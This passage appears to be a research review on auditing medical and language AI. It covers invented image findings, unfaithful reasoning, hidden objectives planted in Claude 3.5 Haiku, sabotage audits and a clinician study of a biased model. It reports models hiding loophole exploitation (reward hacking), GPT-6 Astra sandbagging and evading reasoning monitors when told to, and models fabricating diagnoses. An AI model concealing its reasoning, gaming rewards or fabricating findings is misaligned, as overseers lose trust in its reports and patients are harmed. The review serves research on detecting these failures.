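A reader of the exam could notice this clue without access to the model. But an attribution map of the X-ray wouldn't show it, because the model isn't using the X-ray.

### Descriptions of images that did not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) examined what models write when an image is missing. The researchers asked 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, without supplying any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such an invented image a mirage. When prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

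The invented findings were often alarming. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. Its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, a doctor reading the resulting report would have no sign that it was missing.

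Asadi and colleagues also compared models' scores on six standard collections with and without the images and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. This measure exaggerates the effect because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

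The researchers trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than every leading model they compared it with, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also produced explanations that could pass for descriptions of the X-rays. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays. The result doesn't show that the leading models used the same clues in the text, since the small model was trained specifically for this test.

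The obvious fix is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 240 of the 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But luck alone would remove nearly half of the questions, since at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of them. A score below the 20% expected from guessing also suggests that the wording of many of the remaining questions favours a wrong answer. The 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues selected for their own improved test show the same pattern, with models averaging 5.2% without the image and 26.6% with the full input. Filtered tests like these can help to compare models,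 but their scores don't measure how well a model interprets images.

### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain the behaviour with a result from information theory. Training reduces a model's loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

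H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) measures how uncertain the answer is to someone who has read only the question, and H(A | Q, V) measures how uncertain it is to someone who has also seen the image. The difference, I, is the information the image adds about the answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the image always shows which is correct. If the text makes them equally likely, a model that ignores the image has an average loss of 1 bit. If the text makes one answer 90% likely, the average loss is about 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less training rewards a model for using the image.

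The penalty is still greater than zero, so this argument alone doesn't explain why a model would ignore images. The results from Gu and colleagues also show that models do use them. The paper's second point seems more important. The training data almost never contain a missing or mismatched image, so training doesn't teach a model to decline in those cases.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this by adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. They tried it on 10 models, some with several random seeds. Before the training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions with a blank or wrong image. Afterwards they did so for 3–18%, and the remaining failures mostly involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models sometimes refuse when the image was valid. The rate of these refusals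 ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four copies of one model that differed only in their seeds. An extra training term taken directly from the theory had little effect without the added images.

### Removing the right answer

Researchers can also alter a text-only exam to test how models choose answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was then the correct choice. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini write out long reasoning before they answer, which seems to have helped.

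Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of pattern matching because they consider the medical reasoning required to be the same. But it isn't quite the same, since a model only has to pick the best option in the original question, while in the new one it has to rule out every remaining option. A doctor who was unsure might also do worse on the new question.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and told five models that they could decline to choose. On 250 such questions from MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked an option least often (55%) and Claude Opus 4.7 most often (81%), with GPT-5.4 at 64%. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced these rates to 48% for Gemini, 65% for Claude and 42% for GPT-5.4.

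In a more worrying open-ended case, they described a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis and asked models for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes. In some of those runs, the models also named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, so their responses would have counted as correct if scored only on diagnosis.

### Whether newer models still fail

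The models in the 2025 studies are now old, but later ones had similar faults. *Hearsay* (2026) tested three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude, and found that they still diagnosed images they had not received. Claude answered melanoma 94% of the time when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole", but always refused when the researchers changed just one word, making it a "skin lesion".

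No published test with missing images seems to include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026. Both were among the 31 models that *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested on 333 cases written with clinicians. In each case, the model interviewed a simulated patient, ordered examinations and recorded a diagnosis. To pass, it had to make the right diagnosis, ask about every topic the clinicians considered essential and use every required tool correctly.

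| Model | Right diagnosis | All required tools used | Passed the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 24.3% |

The standard is harsh because a model fails a case if it omits a single required tool. The typical case requires five tools, so a model that used each one 85% of the time would use all five in only about 44% of cases. The low pass rates mean that in many cases a model reached the right diagnosis without all the checks that the clinicians wanted, but not that these models assess patients badly most of the time.

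### What the written reasons add

The medical tests give little reason to expect models to explain truthfully how they chose their answers. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the reasoning models wrote about real images and about images they never received. Gu and colleagues examined explanations by hand and found correct answers justified with features that were not in the picture. If explanations were truthful, a reader could use them to spot answers that a model chose because of an option's length.

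In *Hearsay*, the model's reasons could also contradict its answer. In the condition where diagnoses depended most on the patient's demographic details, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with text acknowledging that the image was missing, but Claude still filled in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would record a diagnosis, even though a person who checked only the text would think the model had behaved properly.

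These comparisons show that the written reasons can be wrong about the image, but they don't show how the model reached its answer. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59, which the model answers without writing out any steps.

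They traced two parallel paths. One works with the approximate sizes of the numbers and produces a total near 92. The other works with the last digits, 6 and 9, and produces a total ending in 5. If the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers did not find it in the model's computation. The model had probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying, which it learned to imitate, while it learned to add by having to predict the result in one step.

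The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the example is evidence against trusting explanations given afterwards. It does not show whether reasoning written before the answer is more trustworthy.

### How circuit tracing works and what it leaves out

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that avoids this problem by building a replacement model. Researchers train a component called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process the information at each position in the text. The transcoder uses millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. A person can look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "number ending in 6".

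For a particular prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active s is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. If "number ending in 6" has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to "sum ending in 5", it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The researchers remove the weakest connections and group similar features. They then suppress groups of features inside the original model to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. This check is needed because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output in a different way.

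The graphs leave out a lot. In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement for a whole 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt to make the outputs match, and the graphs don't explain what the correction contains. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, so the graphs can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfactory for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

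The evidence for the two addition paths is good, but it can't rule out another path that the transcoder failed to capture. Tracing a medical diagnosis this way would also be difficult, because the text is much longer than a sum and nobody knows in advance what the steps should be.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. They asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4. The graph showed that it had used the suggested 4 to choose the 0.8. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the researchers' summary, the model starts from the result and then finds steps that lead to it.

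### Hints in the question

Most studies of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful change the input rather than examine the model's internals. Researchers put a hint in the question, see whether the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes a model's answer on 40 questions and the model mentions the hint in 10 of them, its reasoning is faithful about the hint's influence in 25% of those cases.

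Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A for new questions and wrote reasons that supported it. The researchers reviewed 426 such explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern.

Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option and an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that let them score highly without solving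 the task. The models used the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Reasoning models look better in other comparisons. *Lie to Me* (2026), which revisits the question with open models, cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That study used only one type of hint, in which the prompt suggests that someone favours an answer. The faithfulness rate evidently depends on the hint as well as the model, so a figure such as 25% doesn't measure how much of a model's reasoning is true.

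Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. It tested models on pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a separate justification each time, can't have reached both answers from the facts it cites. This happened systematically in 13% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs but in only 0.04% of those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. Together, the two sets of results suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom invented reasons on ordinary questions but often left out an influence that would have been awkward to mention, so its explanations could fail to reveal a shortcut.

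### Reasoning that a model has to write down

There is a good argument that these findings don't extend to harder tasks. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing any steps, so it doesn't have to mention the hint. But a transformer can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. If a task takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a person who reads the text will see at least part of the work.

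In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, repeated the experiment of Chen and colleagues with hints that took effort to decode. When a hint was too complex for a model to use without written reasoning, that reasoning nearly always showed the model using it. This is encouraging for monitoring, which aims to detect when a model is planning something harmful. A monitor needs only some sign of the plan, not a complete account of the model's reasoning.

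Researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is the extent to which someone can detect or predict a model's behaviour from what it writes. *Lie to Me* describes research showing that one can be present without the other, because reasoning can appear faithful and still omit a key factor.

The reply is less helpful for the medical exams. A model can pick the longest option, or connect the words "skin mole" with melanoma, without writing out any reasoning. It could use either clue and then write several paragraphs about the image. Written reasoning would probably be more informative about a long task, such as planning treatment for a patient with several diseases, but this would need testing too.

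### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers now depend on models' written reasoning to supervise them. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called this reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that this kind of monitoring had become harder.

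OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on tests of controlling its own reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

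These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it does without that instruction. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else, and infers from this that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

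That inference relies on the same argument as METR's reply, and it may well be right for now. But as models improve, they can probably do more without writing anything down, so the range of tasks that a monitor can't follow would grow. Forkast also claims that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. This would let the model do more steps without writing them down, but OpenAI's overview doesn't mention the design. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

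One such check for a model that reads medical images is to run each case again without the image or with a different one. If the diagnosis stays the same, the image probably didn't affect it, however well the report describes the image. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart images that makes such comparisons stopped describing images it hadn't been given altogether, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The models inside it still described missing images when the researchers tested them alone.

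## Tests with planted errors: whether explanations find them

If an audit of a real model finds nothing, usually nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed the fault. Success stories such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs show that heatmaps can expose shortcuts, but not how many they have missed.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the wolves in the snow. They then know what a faithful explanation should show and can measure how often a method shows it. They can also measure false alarms by applying the method to a sound model. The computer scientist Julius Adebayo led three studies of this kind.

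### Replacing a network's weights with random numbers

The crudest way to plant an error is to destroy what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the largest network, they started with the layers nearest the output and worked back in 17 steps until no trained weights remained. If a heatmap stays the same throughout, it can't have depended on anything the network learned.

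The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test because its heatmaps changed. GradCAM, a coarser method based on the network's last convolutional layer, passed too. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, also failed.

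Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, gave mixed results. The bird was still visible in their heatmaps after several steps of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on black, with white pixels equal to 1 and black pixels equal to 0, a white pixel's score is the same as its gradient, which might be 0.3 in the trained network and −0.2 in the random one. Every black pixel scores 0 in both, so the digit stands out whatever the network has learned. One version of relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tag, is equivalent to gradient × input on some common networks.

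Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces sharp boundaries in a picture without a trained model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the heatmaps from guided backpropagation. Someone who sees a crisp outline of a bird in such a heatmap may conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

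In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still produced a reasonable-looking explanation that highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

A method that fails these tests is no use for finding out what a model has learned. Passing them doesn't show that a method's explanations are correct, because a heatmap can change with the model's weights and still be wrong.

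### Disputes about the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures used. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A good heatmap should highlight the object that determines the network's answer. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so the researchers saw no reason in such tests to prefer either method.

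*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomised weights, and so pass the test. But it suggests that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier, so a changed heatmap could partly reflect noise. The paper also notes that the result depends on how the random weights are chosen.

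The evidence against guided backpropagation extends beyond the 2018 experiments. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found the same failure in another large network, and some versions of relevance propagation also failed. They cite a proof by Leon Sixt and colleagues that the calculation in this family of methods converges on a matrix of rank one, which in practice means that the heatmap keeps nearly the same pattern whatever the upper layers contain.

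Both sets of results can be right. A method that ignores the upper layers could still distinguish the digit network from the shape network if their lower layers had learned to respond to different objects. Such a method might find a shortcut in one network and miss it in another, and its user wouldn't know which had happened.

### Faults in the data, the network and the input

Random weights are an unrealistic fault, because developers would notice the network's useless predictions. The 2020 study therefore also included planted faults that developers might encounter in practice.

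| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Mostly the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | Nearly the same picture for a right and a wrong label |
| Damaged network | Randomised weights from the top layer down | No change with several methods |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things | Often a similar picture, but with the pixels ranked differently |

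The network with the shortcut could distinguish sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from 15 methods with the heatmaps they expected, and the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. The comparison was lenient because each expected heatmap was partly based on the method's own heatmap of an empty background. When compared with a plain mask that covered the whole background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

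The failure on wrong labels is probably a limit of heatmaps in general, because a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the picture.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one with the shortcut. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

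Participants rejected the models with the other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They could judge the breeds because dogs are familiar, but most people looking at X-rays would have to rely more on the heatmaps.

### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

An engineer who suspects that a hospital's tag is influencing a classifier can look at the heatmap of a tagged X-ray, but one who doesn't suspect it has to notice the problem first. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the two situations separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

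The researchers planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one category. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other categories. They counted the network as faulty if it then reclassified more than 85% of these pictures into the category with the planted cue. Sound networks reclassified less than 10% of them this way.

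Besides heatmaps, the study covered two methods that the earlier work had barely examined. Concept activation starts with a set of pictures that share a feature, such as a tag, so someone has to think of the tag in advance. The researchers train a probe to separate these pictures from others, then measure how much a category's score changes along the probe's direction. Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most affected the error on a given test picture, and it reveals the tag only if that test picture has one.

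Heatmaps and concept activation usually revealed the tag or stripes when the researchers knew to look for them. Both methods had trouble with the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

To simulate a user who doesn't suspect the planted cue, the researchers compared heatmaps from faulty and sound networks on images without the cue. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation, so those heatmaps would give almost no warning. With the plain gradient it was 0.37, which the researchers count as weak similarity. The gradient heatmaps therefore differed between the two networks, but an engineer with only the faulty network would have nothing to compare them with.

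Heatmaps also produced false alarms. When a network without the planted error received a tagged picture, its heatmap often highlighted the tag, although the tag had almost no effect on the network's output.

In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated models for deployment on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings:

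| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked when participants had no warning, since a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. This is a little harsh, because unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 would probably not stop a company from using the model, and the ratings don't show how many people identified the cue.

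The comparison on pictures without the cue is harder than some real audits. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, so a random sample of ten heatmaps had an 89% chance of including at least one tagged picture. If the cue were in only 1% of pictures, the chance would be about 10%. Grouping the heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, makes rare cues easier to find.

### Comparison with a clean model

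In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) planted cues that imitated camera flaws, such as dust on the lens or a faulty sensor. They wanted to make public pictures useless to companies that copy them for training. In one collection, the sensor cue reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 87% to 40%.

Müller and colleagues measured how far each network's heatmaps differed from those of a network trained on clean data. With one common method, two clean networks differed by 7.5 units, and the sensor cue raised the difference to 15.9. They say in their results that a change this large should allow people to identify the shortcut, but they write in their abstract that even simple shortcuts are difficult to detect.

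The measurement shows that the heatmaps contained evidence of the fault, but a developer could repeat it only with a clean copy of the data. A developer who had one could more simply test the faulty network on the clean pictures and see the drop in accuracy. The distance also doesn't identify the cue, so someone would still have to interpret the heatmaps.

All these studies concern accidental faults, but other researchers have shown that someone who wants to hide a fault can keep it from showing in a model's post hoc explanations.

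### A hidden objective in a language model

Researchers have used the same design on language models, planting a hidden objective as the fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a contest in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

The fault involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training by imitating human ratings. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wrote fictional documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. The model also began to exploit the other five and new ones described only in a prompt. This suggests it had learned a general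 objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

| Team | Access | Total hours worked | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts only | More than 70 | No |

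A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal states into features a person can label, much as the transcoders in circuit tracing do. Team 1's only auditor gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One of them was also active on the fictional documents, which led the auditor to the answer.

The time of 1.5 hours overstates how much the tool helped. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organisers split after this one person, working in New York, solved the problem before most of the Californian members were awake. The remaining members had the same tool and took three times as long as Team 3, which worked without it. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning, with the same sentence as the query, would have ranked one of the fictional documents 20th. Such a search uses a small separate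 model and needs no access to the model under investigation.

In follow-up tests, the autoencoder succeeded where the search failed. For example, a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe activated a feature linked to the fictional documents, whereas a search based on such a conversation usually missed those documents. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests. They conclude that interpretability can help audits in principle, but that more blind contests are needed to show that it helps in practice.

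Access to the training data probably mattered more. All three successful teams found the fictional documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text samples they received. Team 3 was allowed to use the weights but only questioned the model. It wrote the start of the model's answer as if the model were privately listing things not to mention, then let the model continue. About 11% of the continuations referred to reward models or to training with them. The team was about to search the data for such terms when it found the documents through an invented name that recurred in them.

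Team 4 could also question the model but had no data to check its guesses against, and it identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours. The teams also differed in size and experience, so the contest can't isolate the effect of access. Still, an outside auditor who can only send prompts is in much the same position as Team 4.

### An audit for sabotage in 2026

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model that anyone can use to test auditing methods. The next month, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They used five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or adding bugs to code. They didn't train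 them to hide the sabotage.

An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations across the models, scored them and wrote summaries. One researcher then had two hours to judge the models from this material.

| Auditor | Saboteurs identified | Sound models wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Agent and researcher | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The agent had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but they barely changed its averages. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.04. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

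This audit examined behaviour rather than internal states, so it doesn't show whether interpretability would have helped. It was also easier than the 2025 contest, because the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions. Treutlein and colleagues list concealed sabotage and models that recognise when they are being tested as harder cases for future work.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Some of these detection rates come from very few cases. After three successes in three attempts, we can be 95% confident only that the audit would catch more than about 37% of similar saboteurs. We have no such statistical guarantee for other kinds of fault, because researchers choose what to plant and can plant only faults they have thought of.

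Planted shortcuts are usually strong and simple, so that researchers can be sure the model relies on them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes them from accidental correlations. An accidental cue may appear in only some images, and the model may combine it with legitimate evidence, as the Waterbirds model did. A method that misses an obvious planted blur will probably miss subtler natural ones, and even one that finds a planted tag may not find a cue spread across the whole image.

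In language models, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their contest may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because the fictional documents stated the key facts outright. A natural objective might emerge from millions of examples, none of which describes it. But they had also trained the model to keep its objective secret, and a natural fault might be easier to uncover by questioning.

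Even with a well-measured detection rate, a developer can't tell how likely an alarm is to be correct without knowing what share of models are faulty. Suppose a method flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. In an experiment where half the models are faulty, 80% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in ten is faulty, as may happen in practice, 100 models produce 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third are correct. Nobody knows the true share of faulty models, so a developer has to check each alarm by changing the suspected cue and testing the model again.

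## Clinicians shown a biased model and its explanations

The people who rated models in the planted-error studies were deciding whether a company should sell or use them, whereas a doctor has to decide about one prediction for one patient. An explanation that reveals a fault protects the patient only if the doctor notices the fault and acts on it. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, University of Michigan researchers tested whether hospital clinicians would do this. US regulators had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

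### The experiment and its results

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. In an online survey, each received nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

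The first two vignettes had no AI input, so the researchers could measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see a heatmap on the X-ray as well. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three.

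The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these biases. The researchers trained a model to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over were given a high likelihood of pneumonia. The model's heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

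| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from unaided, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% (68.3% to 77.8%) | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model caused about one extra wrong judgement in every nine. Heatmaps reduced this loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a recovery of nearly two-thirds of the loss. Heatmaps are therefore very unlikely to undo all of the harm, but the study doesn't prove that they are useless against a biased model.

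The drop in accuracy came mainly from a drop in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Specificity would be expected to drop if clinicians were accepting the model's false alarms, such as a prediction of pneumonia in an old patient who did not have it.

The study was an online survey, whereas clinicians on a hospital ward can examine the patient again or ask a colleague. The participants were also younger than average, and radiologists might understand heatmaps better than the clinicians who treat these patients. But half of the AI predictions came from a biased model, so participants had several chances to become suspicious.

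### Why people overlook a visible fault

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap is and what it shows about the particular patient. A clinician who has rarely seen a heatmap doesn't know how much colour outside the lungs is normal. The planted-error studies found that heatmaps of networks that work properly can also highlight irrelevant objects, so a careful reader might reasonably dismiss a highlighted bone.

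An explanation also takes time and attention that could go to the patient's details. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found signs of this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some could also see the formula.

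The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $700,000 for two bathrooms that few buyers would want. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The formula was an exact explanation, so the problem was how people used it.

The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among participants warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These results fit the suspicion, although they come from lay people and a single task. Seeing a short formula helped people predict the model's output but not notice when it was wrong.

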